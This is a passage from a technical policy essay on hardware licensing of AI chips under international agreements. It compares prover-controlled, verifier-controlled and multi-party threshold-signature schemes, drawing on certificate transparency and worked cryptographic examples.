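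3. Each licence gives enough information about the permitted work for the Verifier to check it.
4. The Verifier can respond before a violation is complete.

### Hardware that cannot run unlicensed

The first premise has to hold for the chips the Prover has declared and for any it has hidden. Inspectors can examine declared chips for signs of tampering. Hidden chips are harder because they may have no lock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by Epoch AI, a research group, of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They conclude that hundreds of thousands of chips, and perhaps millions, have no known owner. They also report that satellites reliably find data centres of more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Hidden chips weaken every licensing design, whoever holds the signing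 key.

Power readings can help at declared sites. If a building is drawing full power and the Prover has issued no licences for it, the Verifier has a good reason to inspect. Power use that matches the licences is much weaker evidence of compliance. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) considers an operator who controls the workload, number formats and clock speeds, and notes that a power meter cannot by itself confirm that the declared computation ran.

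### Seeing every licence

When the Prover signs the licences, the Verifier does not automatically know how many there are, as it would if it signed them itself. It therefore needs evidence that no copy of the signing key exists outside the licence server and that every licence leaving the server is recorded.

Both sides could watch the server generate its keys inside a protected module, then set up a monitored boundary around the server. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes such a boundary for a whole AI data centre. Devices on every cable compute a hash of the data going in or out, a short fingerprint that changes if the data change. The Verifier receives only the hashes. An optical splitter gives the Prover a copy of the signal sent to the Verifier, so the Prover can confirm that nothing else is reaching the Verifier.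 The Prover stores the original data, and the Verifier can later demand a random sample for checking in a secure facility. The design doesn't require a processor that both sides trust, but it assumes that somebody physically guards the site against hidden transmitters and extra cables.

A licence server sends much less data than a data centre, all of it in a fixed format, so its traffic should be easier to record. But the boundary also has to stop much smaller leaks. Cankaya and colleagues want to prevent the Prover from smuggling out significant amounts of data, such as the results of undeclared work, whereas a signing key may be only 32 bytes long. Some signature methods use a random number that the signer chooses, and a server that has been tampered with could leak the key through those numbers a few bits at a time. The parties could prevent this by choosing a method that allows only one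 valid signature per message, but they would still have to rule out every other way of getting 32 bytes past the boundary.

The Verifier can reduce its dependence on the boundary by checking the chips as well. Each chip could count the licences it has accepted and sign a report of the total on request. If a chip reports more licences than the Prover has disclosed for it, the Prover has issued some in secret. The sampling arithmetic that Cankaya and colleagues use for data records also works here. If a fraction *p* of the chips have received secret licences, a random sample of *k* chips will include at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. For example, if 1,000 of a million declared chips have received secret licences (*p* = 0.1%), checking 3,200 chips has about a 96% chance of finding at least one. To prevent the Prover from forging the reports, each chip needs a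 protected counter and its own secret key.

### Commitments to each licence

The Prover may not want to reveal immediately which sites are receiving licences. It can send the Verifier a signed commitment to each licence instead:

*c* = *H*(*r* ‖ *m*)

Here *m* is the licence, *r* is a long random number, ‖ means that the two are joined, and *H* is a hash function. If the Verifier later asks to see the licence, the Prover reveals *r* and *m*, and the Verifier recomputes *c*. The Prover cannot find a different licence that gives the same *c*, and the Verifier cannot work out the licence from *c* alone. Licences are so regular that, without the random number, the Verifier could hash every plausible licence and look for a match.

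A commitment also hides how much work the licence permits. If every licence permits the same amount, the Verifier can still calculate the total by counting commitments. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies the same approach to records of AI workloads. The Prover commits to all the records, and the Verifier later checks random samples. The Verifier would also notice if the commitments stopped arriving.

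### Web certificates as a precedent

The web already has a large system for exposing improper signatures, called certificate transparency. When a browser connects to a secure website, it checks a certificate, which is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to that site. Hundreds of organisations, known as certificate authorities, can issue certificates, and any of them could issue a false one for almost any site. Certificate transparency uses public logs to make false certificates easier to discover.

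Before issuing a certificate, the authority usually submits a preliminary version to several logs. Each log returns a signed timestamp, its operator's promise to add the entry, typically within 24 hours. The authority puts the timestamps in the final certificate. Browsers accept only certificates with these timestamps, so an authority cannot defeat the system by keeping a certificate out of the logs, according to *SoK* (2023), a survey of such logs. Treitz and Künnemann (2026) found in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* that the major browsers with published policies require at least two timestamps and trust only seven or eight log operators.

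The logs are append-only, meaning that an operator cannot alter or remove old entries without detection. Each log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash represents the whole log. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling specify a newer version of the system in *RFC 9162*. They state that an operator can prove that a log of *n* entries still contains all of an earlier version by supplying at most ⌈log<sub>2</sub> *n*⌉ + 1 hashes. For ten billion licences, that would be at most 35 hashes, or about a kilobyte. They note that the same method could log any kind of data.

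The logs have helped to catch offenders. Treitz and Künnemann cite Symantec, a certificate authority whose improper certificates turned up in the logs, but they stress that the system makes misconduct visible without preventing it. The original specification, *Certificate Transparency* (2013), leaves site owners to decide how to respond to an unexpected certificate.

If a web certificate authority misbehaves, browser makers can stop trusting its certificates, which can put it out of business. A Verifier cannot make the Prover's chips stop accepting the Prover's key.

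The web system can also draw on evidence from people who have no reason to protect a dishonest authority. A dishonest log operator can issue a timestamp for a certificate and then leave it out of the log, or show different versions of the log to different readers. Treitz and Künnemann used automated proofs and found that the basic system reliably identifies the culprits only if the log operators are honest. Chrome has an auditing scheme that removes the need for that assumption. Users who opt in send a random selection of the certificates they have encountered to a Google monitor, which checks that the logs include them. In a licensing system, the evidence would have to come from chips in the Prover's possession, so the Verifier would need to be confident that the Prover had not tampered with the chips' reports.

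### Matching licences to the permitted work

A complete record of licences shows how much computing the Prover has authorised. To check what the computing was for, the Verifier needs each licence to identify a declared job as well as a chip and an amount of work. The Verifier also needs evidence that the declaration is true, because the chip doesn't check the purpose.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of its chips' activities and lets others verify it. Verifiers can check an entry by, for example, re-running part of the declared job in a data centre that both sides trust. The operator then tries to show that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a violation. A complete licence log would help by providing the total chip-hours, from which the verified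 hours can be subtracted.

Suppose the Prover licenses 100,000 chips for 30 days, or 72 million chip-hours, and the Verifier confirms the purpose of 95% of those hours. If each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, the remaining 3.6 million chip-hours amount to about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about half of a training limit of 10<sup>25</sup>. A developer can save a partly trained model and continue later, so the unexplained work from two such months would be enough to exceed the limit. The Verifier therefore has to keep a running total of unexplained work.

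Hardware can make some declarations easier to believe. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting chips communicate quickly within groups of, for example, 128, but only slowly with anything outside their group. The outside connection would be fast enough to deliver text from a finished model, but too slow for the groups to train a large model together efficiently. A licence for text generation on such a group would be fairly credible even if the Verifier never saw the code.

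Licences are less useful for rules about which models may run or how people may use them. Cankaya argues that totals, such as the amount of training or the share of chips used for it, reveal too little about compliance with such rules. He proposes recording enough evidence to identify each workload. Under an agreement with these rules, the licence log would be an index to that evidence.

### Time to respond

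Harack and colleagues distinguish the time when the Prover acts from the times when it commits to what it did, when the Verifier checks, and when any enforcement follows. Prover-controlled licensing can prevent a violation only if the commitment, check and enforcement are all complete before the forbidden work is finished.

In a 13-week training run with weekly licences, the Verifier might see a large group of licences for one site in the first week. If it then takes four weeks to investigate and two weeks to apply diplomatic pressure, the run will still be only about half finished. Six weeks would be far too long if the violation were a two-day job to adapt an existing model for a forbidden purpose. Shorter licences would produce evidence more often, but they wouldn't speed up the investigation or the diplomacy.

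Advance notice would help, so an agreement could require the Prover to commit to its licences two weeks before they take effect. Issuing a licence without notice would then be a breach in itself, although the chips would still accept it. Web certificates work similarly. An authority that signs a preliminary certificate makes a binding statement that it intends to issue the final one, and Laurie and colleagues treat an improper preliminary certificate as equivalent to an improper final one, even if the authority never issues the final certificate.

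The Verifier also needs time to rule out innocent explanations. Cankaya notes that a hash mismatch may come from cheating, a random hardware fault or an error in the checking software. A cheat can pass off violations as faults if the parties treat every mismatch as a possible fault, but the agreement will soon collapse if they treat every mismatch as a violation. He suggests that the parties agree beforehand on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that must end by identifying either a technical error or deliberate cheating.

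### What a self-granted licence enforces

A licence that the Prover grants to itself enforces nothing when the Prover is a government that has decided to break the agreement openly. The government can sign licences for the forbidden work, and when it leaves the agreement, it keeps its chips, its key and nearly all its computing power.

The objection is weaker when the government is trying to comply. Private companies own much of the hardware, but they don't hold the signing key. If a company wanted to exceed the agreed limits, the government could refuse it licences, and its chips would stop working. The licences would then enforce the agreement within the Prover's territory, though not against the Prover's government.

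The locks also make secret work harder to pass off as a mistake. Under voluntary reporting, an operator can leave out a job and later blame poor record-keeping. If the chips need licences and the Verifier sees every licence, somebody has to break a lock, copy the key or bypass the boundary to run a job secretly. These are unlikely to happen by accident, so evidence of unlicensed use would be evidence of a serious breach.

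Cankaya draws on work by Aumann and Lindell about attackers who want to stay hidden. Such an attacker has reason to hold back if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty for being caught exceeds the expected gain. A complete licence record raises the chance of detection, but the penalty has to come from elsewhere, such as sanctions or the other side's withdrawal. Neither deters a state that no longer cares about being caught.

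### When chips require the Verifier's countersignature

The agreement could make its records more reliable by copying the web's rule that browsers reject unlogged certificates. The Verifier would run the log, and the chips would accept a licence only if the log had countersigned it. With public keys *K*<sub>P</sub> for the Prover and *K*<sub>V</sub> for the log, a chip would accept licence *m* only if

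Verify(*K*<sub>P</sub>, *m*, *s*<sub>P</sub>) and Verify(*K*<sub>V</sub>, *m*, *s*<sub>V</sub>)

both succeeded. A secret copy of the Prover's key would then be useless on its own, because the Prover would have to show the Verifier every licence before using it.

The Verifier could also stop the chips by declining to countersign, and neither party could issue a licence alone. This is distributed licensing under a two-of-two rule, even if the agreement describes the Verifier as only keeping a record.

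The parties might try to limit this power by declaring that a countersignature means only that the Verifier has seen the licence. Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015) make a similar distinction in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, where independent witnesses who countersign an authority's statements can give one signature for having seen a statement and another for having validated it. An agreement could oblige the Verifier to give the first kind for every properly formed licence. Refusing would then breach the agreement, but it would still stop the chips. If the Verifier countersigned commitments instead of readable licences, it could not single out particular sites, although it could still refuse every commitment.

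Chips could also accept a licence without a countersignature after, say, a week. This would protect the Prover if the Verifier refused to sign, but it would remove the guarantee that the Verifier sees every licence. A chip cannot detect whether the Verifier refused or the Prover never asked, so the Prover could create a secret licence, wait a week and use it.

On the web, a refusal by one log matters less because an authority can go to another. An agreement could likewise let the Prover choose among logs run by neutral countries. The Verifier would lose its veto and would have to trust each country to report what its log had signed. Syta and colleagues collected signatures from 8,000 witnesses in about two seconds, so a chip could rely on a very large group and require signatures from only half of it. Control would still be shared, with the power to refuse spread among more parties.

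A sealed device on the Prover's territory could record and countersign every licence automatically. If the Verifier could not switch the device off, it would have no veto over licences. The Verifier would then rely on the Prover being unable to open the device or block its reports unnoticed. The Prover keeps sole control only if its chips can run without the Verifier's cooperation, so the Verifier has to detect missing records by other means.

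### Hiding the licence server

Keeping the key protects the Prover from foreign pressure, because no other state can disable its chips by refusing a signature. The Prover also doesn't have to send licence requests abroad. It still has to protect its own licence server, since an attack that destroyed the only server would stop the chips once their current licences ran out.

Harack and colleagues suggest that the Prover might be able to hide the server's location to protect it from physical attack. They describe a possible method in a separate proposal for small military data centres. Both sides would inspect the equipment at a shared facility and seal it in a standard shipping container fitted with tamper sensors. The Prover would then move the container to a secret location and route its messages through the Prover's own network. If the Verifier lost contact for longer than an agreed time,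 the Prover would have to return the container for inspection. A licence server would need much less space than a data centre, so it should be easier to hide.

The sensors could reveal the container's location. The Verifier might cause a small earthquake or an electromagnetic pulse and estimate the location from when the sensors registered the disturbance. Shielding and less precise sensors would make this harder, but the sensors would also provide less evidence about tampering.

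Hiding the server also makes it harder to show that the key has stayed inside. Cankaya doubts that seals and sensors alone will provide full assurance against a highly capable state in the near future, so he assumes continuous physical monitoring. The Verifier cannot post guards at a site if it isn't allowed to know the location. Most of the evidence about secret licences would then have to come from checking chips at known data centres.

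## Licensing controlled by the Verifier

A Verifier that signs the licences itself doesn't need to monitor the Prover's licence server. It can also refuse to sign, which lets it stop machines that another state owns and guards.

### Stopping chips by doing nothing

Before imposing sanctions, officials have to agree that a breach has happened, choose a response and often persuade allies to join in. The forbidden work can continue in the meantime. Under verifier-controlled licensing, officials can withhold the next licence while they still disagree about the evidence.

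The Verifier can also respond to things that a chip cannot detect. Petrie and colleagues distinguish fixed rules, which apply equally to every chip, from "discretionary" enforcement, which lets an authority act against a particular owner. CNAS gives the example of an owner who refuses legally required verification. Petrie suggested that regulators could delay licences more widely if a new AI system showed very dangerous capabilities. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes offline licensing in its plan for a "Compute Pause Button", which would temporarily halt training above a set amount of computation. A basic licence cannot restrict the pause to that training, because a chip without a licence stops its harmless work too.

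The chips could also stop when nobody intended it. A cyberattack on the Verifier's licensing office, or a strike by its staff, could shut down data centres in another country.

### Chips reported missing

Some AI chips disappear through theft or loss in transit. A government could falsely report chips missing and move them to a secret data centre. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) call this the "missing chips problem". They note that the excuse is plausible only if a fair number of chips really go missing, so better tracking would weaken it.

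Suppose a state with a million declared chips reports 1% of them missing. If each performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, as in the earlier example, those 10,000 chips could reach a training limit of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about 29 days. With one-week licences renewed two days early, they could run for at most nine days after the Verifier stopped signing new ones, long enough to do about a third of that work.

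If the Verifier refuses to license missing chips, this also helps a state that has honestly lost some, because its rivals have less reason to fear that the chips are still running. In an agreement with many members, the other members would still have to trust the Verifier not to secretly license the missing chips for an ally.

To refuse licences to particular chips, the Verifier has to know which chip each request comes from. Petrie's firmware licences name the device. In his later design, the request is just a random number, so the Prover could switch off a declared chip and submit requests from a missing one. Total licensed computing would stay the same, but some of it would happen where inspectors couldn't see it. Harack and colleagues suggest a challenge that the hardware must answer using its own private key, which would identify the chip. However, each chip would then contain a secret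 that an attacker might extract, and Petrie designed his main security block to store no secrets.

### Why a state might accept foreign licences

A state that promises to limit its AI development may later have good reasons to break the promise, and its rivals know this. If they expect a breach, they may start preparing for one. The promise is easier to believe if the state lets a rival control the licenses for its chips, because the state is then risking its own computing power. Harack and colleagues say this could be a useful credible commitment, especially if both sides do it, though they admit it looks like a vulnerability at first glance.

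Accepting the licences is also some evidence of good intentions, since a state planning to break the agreement openly would have more to lose from them. This evidence is much weaker if the state thinks it can break the locks.

The parties can take on the risk gradually. Harack and colleagues propose that states move computing power to neutral data centres in stages, keeping pace with one another. Petrie and colleagues describe a similar approach in which the parties take turns restricting some of their chips. With licences, state A could put 5% of its chips under B's control, B could do the same for A, and they could repeat this until all their chips were covered. If B failed to follow at any step, A would have ceded control of only 5% more of its chips than B had.

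A state can also make a commitment without giving a rival any discretion. Petrie and colleagues describe "binding commitments", in which an owner places its own chips under a rule for a fixed time and cannot remove it early. The chips can prove to others that the rule is in force. Binding commitments work only for rules that a chip can check by itself. If the agreement depends on audits or inspections, somebody has to judge the results, and verifier-controlled licensing lets the other side do so.

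### How the Verifier could misuse its power

A Verifier could threaten to withhold licences unless the Prover lowered a tariff or withdrew troops from a disputed border. The chip would respond as it would to a genuine breach, because it cannot check why a licence was withheld. The government that negotiated the agreement might never do this, but a later government would inherit the key and might use it this way.

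The danger would be greatest in a crisis. By then, the Prover might depend on its AI chips for military planning, banking or medical care. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law warns in *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* that disabling chips in health care or critical infrastructure could endanger lives if the systems around them cannot fail safely. The Verifier could also delay its replies and blame a technical fault, leaving the Prover unsure whether the delay was an accident or a threat.

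Ansari regards the main objection to remote disablement as political. He thinks the technology could be developed, but rates the idea as speculative because he expects many states to reject a system that concentrates so much leverage in one place.

Aarne and Petrie show that some of this leverage could be intentional. They consider giving each bloc the power to disable much of the other's AI computing, so that a state that had fallen behind could press the leading state to slow down or share its technology. They don't expect states to use this power regularly. An agreement would have to specify whether such demands were legitimate, since the leading state might call them blackmail.

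### Which limits the hardware can enforce

The agreement could include a published list of the only acceptable reasons for withholding a licence and require the Verifier to state which one applied. The Verifier could still break this promise, because no chip can make it sign a licence. Deadlines and a neutral record of requests would make an improper refusal easier to prove. Petrie and colleagues think it could be useful for authorities to be able to prove how they have used their discretionary powers.

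**Licences issued ahead.** The Verifier cannot take back a valid licence that the Prover has stored, so hardware can enforce this protection. Storing licences requires numbered ones, like those in Petrie's firmware design, because nonces prevent storage. But a reserve of licences also protects a Prover that is breaking the agreement. In the earlier example, 100,000 chips could reach the limit of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about three days, so a three-month reserve would make refusing new licences nearly useless. A group of 1,000 chips would need more than nine months to reach the same limit. The parties could therefore allow longer reserves for smaller groups of chips, provided that the Prover couldn't combine the groups.

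Hardware could guarantee a minimum amount of computing even without a licence. RAND's fallback to 1% of normal performance would do this, but a million chips at 1% have the combined speed of 10,000 normal chips, which could reach the example limit in about a month if they worked together efficiently. Petrie and colleagues suggest allowing unrestricted work only in small clusters with slow outside connections, or permanently approving specific tasks, such as running a particular model with its safeguards in place. A hospital could then keep using an approved model during a dispute. These guarantees would be hard to build. Owners could keep a faulty version that allowed too much computing, and nobody could withdraw an approval if the model later proved dangerous. The guarantee would also fail if the Verifier could remove it through a firmware update.

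Exempting some hardware from licensing altogether would be simpler. Aarne and Petrie think an agreement could probably exempt consumer graphics chips, as long as nobody could stockpile them for large clusters. The Verifier would then be unable to stop the exempt chips remotely.

If each licence covered a batch of chips that went to randomly chosen owners, the Verifier could not use it to single out one company or hospital, because a refusal would affect many owners at once. The hardware could enforce batch licensing by rejecting any other licence, but the Verifier could still refuse to license any batch.

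Licensing chips in batches makes missing chips harder to deal with. If 1% of chips went missing at random, about 63% of batches of 100 would contain at least one of them, as would almost every batch of 1,000. The Verifier would have to either stop many chips that aren't missing or let the missing ones keep running.

Anonymous requests raise the same problem. Petrie and colleagues note that anonymous location checks would stop the authority from singling out a device, but that the authority could refuse to answer any device that did not identify itself. Anonymity therefore protects the Prover only if the Verifier keeps a promise to answer anonymous requests.

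### Mutual licensing

When states A and B license each other's chips, each can stop the other's chips from working, so each has a reason not to do so first. Harack and colleagues compare this with nuclear deterrence, in which mutual vulnerability is central. Neither side gains from attacking first if the other can still retaliate.

Retaliation should be fairly reliable under mutual licensing. If A refuses to license B's chips, B can still refuse to license A's, because B can keep its signing key in a small protected device that doesn't depend on the chips A has stopped. A would gain nothing by destroying B's licensing site, since A's chips need licences from that site. Stealing B's key would be much more useful, because A could then license its own chips.

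Refusing licences is far less destructive than a nuclear attack, and the Verifier can resume signing later. The Verifier can therefore threaten refusal more believably in response to a modest breach, but it is also more tempted to use this power in an unrelated dispute.

The timing of renewals can give one side an advantage. If one-week licences are renewed two days early, a chip always has between two and nine days of work left. A could renew its own licences, wait until B's were close to renewal and then refuse to renew them. B's chips would stop in about two days, while A's could continue for up to nine. Renewing both sides' licences at the same time would remove most of this advantage.

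The parties also have to decide who builds the security hardware. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could make the protective enclosures for the other's chips, since each would want an enclosure that its rival couldn't open. They advise against doing the same with the processor that enforces the rules, because its maker could add flaws to the licensing mechanism and use them to restrict the other side's chips in unexpected ways.

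### Unequal vulnerability

The nuclear comparison works best when both sides would suffer severely if they refused each other licences. Suppose state A has 10 million licensed chips and 100,000 that run without a licence, while state B has 2 million licensed and 300,000 unlicensed. With every chip running, A has more than four times as many as B. If both states refuse to issue licences, B has three times as many working chips as A. B might decide that this advantage is worth losing most of its own computing power.

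An agreement could put equal numbers of chips under foreign control instead of equal shares. In this example, each state would license 2 million of the other's chips. A would risk less, but B could not stop A's other 8 million chips, so A's commitment would be less convincing.

Two states with the same number of licensed chips may depend on them to different degrees. One may run its banks and hospitals on them while the other uses them mostly for research, which it could postpone. After the agreement begins, a state whose economy comes to rely on AI faster than its rival's will become more vulnerable, even if neither side buys more chips.

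The comparison fails most badly if one side secretly learns to bypass its own locks. It could then refuse licences to the other side and keep its own chips running, much as a country with a perfect missile shield could attack without fearing retaliation. The other side might eventually break its own locks too, but it would lose time learning how. Aarne and Petrie describe the same danger for compulsory firmware updates, where a state that had escaped the restrictions could increase its advantage by refusing to approve updates for everyone else.

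### Licences that set a performance level

With ordinary licences, the Verifier can only let a chip run at full capacity or stop it. Harack and colleagues briefly suggest licences that specify how well the hardware should perform. Two states could then respond to each other in small steps. If state A cut state B's chips to 95% of full performance after a late inspection, B could make a similar cut, and both could restore full performance once they settled the dispute. Harack and colleagues call this "very hypothetical".

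*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) proposes slowing a chip by restricting its memory system. The controls would adjust the size, speed and delay of the chip's shared cache, which stores recently used data, and restrict access to the smaller memories beside its processing units. Ma and Forzani simulated an Nvidia A100 chip running common AI calculations and tightened the restrictions in steps. The strongest restrictions cut performance by about 80%. The chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, a small fraction of a millisecond, and the controls needed very little extra circuitry.

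The effects depended heavily on the task. Reducing one measure of cache size to an eighth of normal cut performance by 80% while the chip processed a user's prompt, but had almost no effect while it generated the reply. Longer cache delays had the opposite pattern. An agreement to reduce performance to 60% would therefore need to specify the tasks used to measure it. Ma and Forzani set aside changes to clock speed because these affect too many kinds of work. But a broad effect might suit a treaty better, and graphics chips can normally adjust their clocks.

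Their experiments tested the use of trained models, so they don't show how well the controls would slow training. They also designed for a different threat, wanting to slow an AI system that might be misbehaving, and assumed that neither the system nor a human attacker could alter the chip's circuits. A Verifier could not assume that a state with its own laboratories would be unable to alter them.

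The Verifier could get a similar result with simpler hardware by licensing fewer clock cycles. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up a licence for 7 × 10<sup>14</sup> cycles in about 4.8 days. One such licence each week would limit the chip to roughly 68% of full-time use, if the Prover couldn't obtain extra licences. The owner could stagger the idle periods across a data centre to keep essential services running. The Verifier could instead refuse licences for a random share of the chips, though this might interrupt large training runs that need all of them.

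Slower chips can still finish forbidden work. At half speed, 100,000 chips would take about six days instead of three to reach the example limit. Small reductions are therefore better for pressuring the other side or gaining time for an investigation than for preventing a serious breach. The parties would also have to agree on what counts as an equal response. A 5% cut would affect 500,000 chips in a fleet of 10 million but only 100,000 in a fleet of 2 million, so each side might see the other's response as an escalation.

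### An exporter's licence and a treaty licence

A state that exports chips with locks of the kind CNAS proposed could use the same technology as a treaty-based system, but it would choose the grounds for refusing a licence and could change them through its own laws. The buyer's government would have no licences to withhold in return, so it could only use other forms of pressure or look for another supplier.

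The Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024) criticises the CNAS proposal as part of an expansion of US government control over computing. It warns that operators who refused to report how they used their chips could lose their licences. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* objects to a similar plan to track and remotely disable exported chips, calling it "an enormous transfer of power to one actor: America".

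Current US proposals for location checks are more limited. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports such checks, says the software could not slow or disable a chip, even if someone moved the chip abroad.

Aarne and Petrie note that an exporter can enforce its own controls without making the mechanism trustworthy to other countries, though a trustworthy mechanism might help its companies sell chips. Under a treaty, both sides would need to inspect the mechanism and confirm whose key it accepts. They could also agree on the grounds for refusing a license, and the Prover could insist on licensing the Verifier's chips in return.

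If exported chips had the exporter's public key permanently wired in, the exporter could still stop them after the two countries signed a treaty, whatever the treaty said about sharing control. The parties would have to replace the chips, accept the exporter's continuing power over them, or add a separate promise about how the exporter would use the key.

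## Licensing that needs several signatures

Parties that share control of a licensing system must ensure that none of them can produce a valid licence alone. One way is for each party to sign with its own key and for the chip to check all the signatures. Alternatively, the parties can use secret sharing, splitting one signing key into pieces and reassembling it whenever they need to sign. With a threshold signature, they also hold pieces of a key, but they sign together without reassembling it.

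### Separate signatures on one licence

The chip stores the public keys *K*<sub>1</sub> to *K*<sub>n</sub> of all *n* parties and the number *k* of signatures it requires. It accepts a licence *m* only if Verify(*K*<sub>i</sub>, *m*, *s*<sub>i</sub>) succeeds for at least *k* different parties. The parties must be different because a chip that only counted valid signatures might accept several from the same party. The countersigned licences described earlier, which needed signatures from both the Prover and the Verifier, are the two-of-two case.

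Each party can generate its key alone, on equipment it trusts, and no party has to take part in a joint calculation. The licence also shows who approved it, which would help in a later dispute over whether someone had misused a vote. The main drawback is that the list of members is inside the chip.

### Splitting one key into shares

Secret sharing can be illustrated with very small numbers. Suppose that the signing key is 7 and that any two of three parties should be able to recover it. All the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 11, so 13 becomes 2. Somebody picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line

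*f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x*

Party 1 receives *f*(1) = 10, party 2 receives *f*(2) = 2 and party 3 receives *f*(3) = 5. Two points determine a line, so any two parties can calculate *f*(0), which is the key. Parties 1 and 2 calculate 2 × *f*(1) − *f*(2) = 20 − 2 = 18, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 11, so the key is 7.

Party 1 learns nothing about the key from its own share. A key of 6 and a slope of 4 would also have given it a share of 10, and for every other possible key there is a slope that fits equally well. To require three parties instead of two, the dealer uses a curve with an *x*<sup>2</sup> term, which takes three points to determine. Real keys are around 256 bits long, but the method is the same.

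Secret sharing stops protecting the key when the parties use it, because some machine has to reassemble the key to sign a licence. Whoever controls that machine could copy the key and issue licences alone from then on. Chips may need new licences every day or week, so the key would be exposed often. Secret sharing is therefore better for protecting backups than for everyday licensing.

### Signing without assembling the key

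In a threshold scheme, as NIST (2025), the American standards agency, defines it, the parties carry out the signing in distributed form while the key stays split among them. The simplest kind uses Schnorr signatures, in which the signer computes

*s* = *r* + *c* × *k*

Here *k* is the signing key, *r* is a new random number, and *c* is a number that anyone can calculate from the licence, the public key and a public counterpart of *r*. The formula uses only addition and multiplication by known numbers, so each party can compute part of it.

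Suppose parties 1 and 2 from the example want to sign a licence for which *c* = 4. They choose random numbers 9 and 4. Since the key equals twice party 1's share minus party 2's, they compute:

- Party 1: 9 + 4 × 2 × 10 = 89, which leaves 1.
- Party 2: 4 − 4 × 2 = −4, which is equivalent to 7.

The two results add up to 8. A single signer with the whole key and the combined random number, 13, would have computed 13 + 4 × 7 = 41, which also leaves 8. Neither party has learned the other's share, because the random numbers hide the shares.

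Practical schemes add steps to stop a dishonest signer from choosing its random number after seeing everyone else's. Threshold signing is harder with ECDSA, the elliptic-curve method that Petrie chose for his security blocks, because its formula multiplies two secret numbers. The parties need extra rounds of cryptography to compute the product without revealing either number.

The extra messages between sites could be a burden if every block needed its own signature. In the earlier example of a million chips, that meant about 116,000 signatures a second. The parties could instead hash all of a chip's nonces into a tree, like the ones in web certificate logs, and sign only the final hash. That would reduce the load to about 12 signatures a second, though each block would also have to check up to 14 hashes.

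### What the chip has to store

| Technique | Stored on the chip | Whole key in one place? | Can the chip tell who signed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate signatures | *n* public keys and the number *k* | There is no joint key | Yes |
| Secret sharing | One public key | Yes, at every signing | No |
| Threshold signature | One public key | Never, if the parties generate it jointly | No |

A threshold scheme can work with one hardwired public key because the shares are pieces of one ordinary signing key. The finished signature is also an ordinary one, so the chip checks it in the usual way. Both *k* and *n* can change without changing the circuit.

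For the same reason, nobody can use the chip to prove that control is shared. An exporter could split its existing key among five countries and the chips would work as before, but nobody could confirm that the exporter had erased its own copy.

Separate signatures need more storage, and how much depends on the signature method. Elliptic-curve public keys take about 32 bytes each, so five need about 160 bytes. ML-DSA, a standard method designed to resist quantum computers, has public keys of 2,592 bytes in its strongest version. Five of those contain about 104,000 bits. At one transistor per bit, they would need more than twice the 40,000 transistors Petrie allowed for an entire security block.

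The chip could instead store a 32-byte hash of the list, and each licence could include the full keys for the chip to hash and check against it. The circuit for checking ML-DSA signatures would still be much larger than Petrie's compact one. It could fit more easily in a single lock for a whole pod than in thousands of tiny blocks.

### How many can issue and how many can block

Under a *k*-of-*n* rule, any *k* of the *n* parties can together issue a licence. Blocking a licence takes at least *n* − *k* + 1 refusals, which leave fewer than *k* parties to sign. The system can lose up to *n* − *k* keys and still issue licences, as long as everyone else cooperates.

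The number of parties needed to issue a licence and the number needed to block one always add up to *n* + 1, so any change that makes it harder for a few parties to license forbidden work also makes it easier for a few to block permitted work.

If each key site is available a fraction *a* of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least *k* are available is

*P* = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *a*<sup>*i*</sup>(1 − *a*)<sup>*n*−*i*</sup>, summed from *i* = *k* to *n*

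where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* sites out of *n*. The table uses *a* = 99%.

| Rule | Needed to issue | Needed to block | Lost keys survived | Availability | Average downtime per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 99.9999% | 32 seconds |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 99.999% | 5 minutes |
| 5-of-5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 95.1% | 18 days |

A 1-of-3 rule provides backups but doesn't share control, since each party can license the chips alone. A 5-of-5 rule gives every party a veto, and losing a single key permanently ends licensing unless its owner has a backup. With 3-of-5, it takes three parties either to issue a licence or to block one.

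The figure for 3-of-5 depends heavily on the sites failing independently. Sites that use the same security module or software may fail together. If one shared fault stopped all five sites 0.1% of the time, availability would drop to about 99.9%, or nearly nine hours of downtime a year. But short outages needn't stop any chips. If operators renew their licences two days early, even a 5-of-5 system can tolerate one site going offline for a day.

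Outages also make it easier to block a licence. Under a 3-of-5 rule, blocking a licence takes three parties when all five sites are working, but only one when two sites are down.

### Replacing a member

If each member signs separately, adding a member requires adding a public key to every chip. If the manufacturer built the list of keys into the circuits instead of storing it in firmware, nobody could add the new key, and a departed member's signature would remain valid for the life of the chip.

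Threshold schemes allow the members to change their shares while keeping the same key. In the small example, they could jointly add a line that passes through zero, such as 5*x*, to the original one:

*f*(*x*) = 7 + 8*x*

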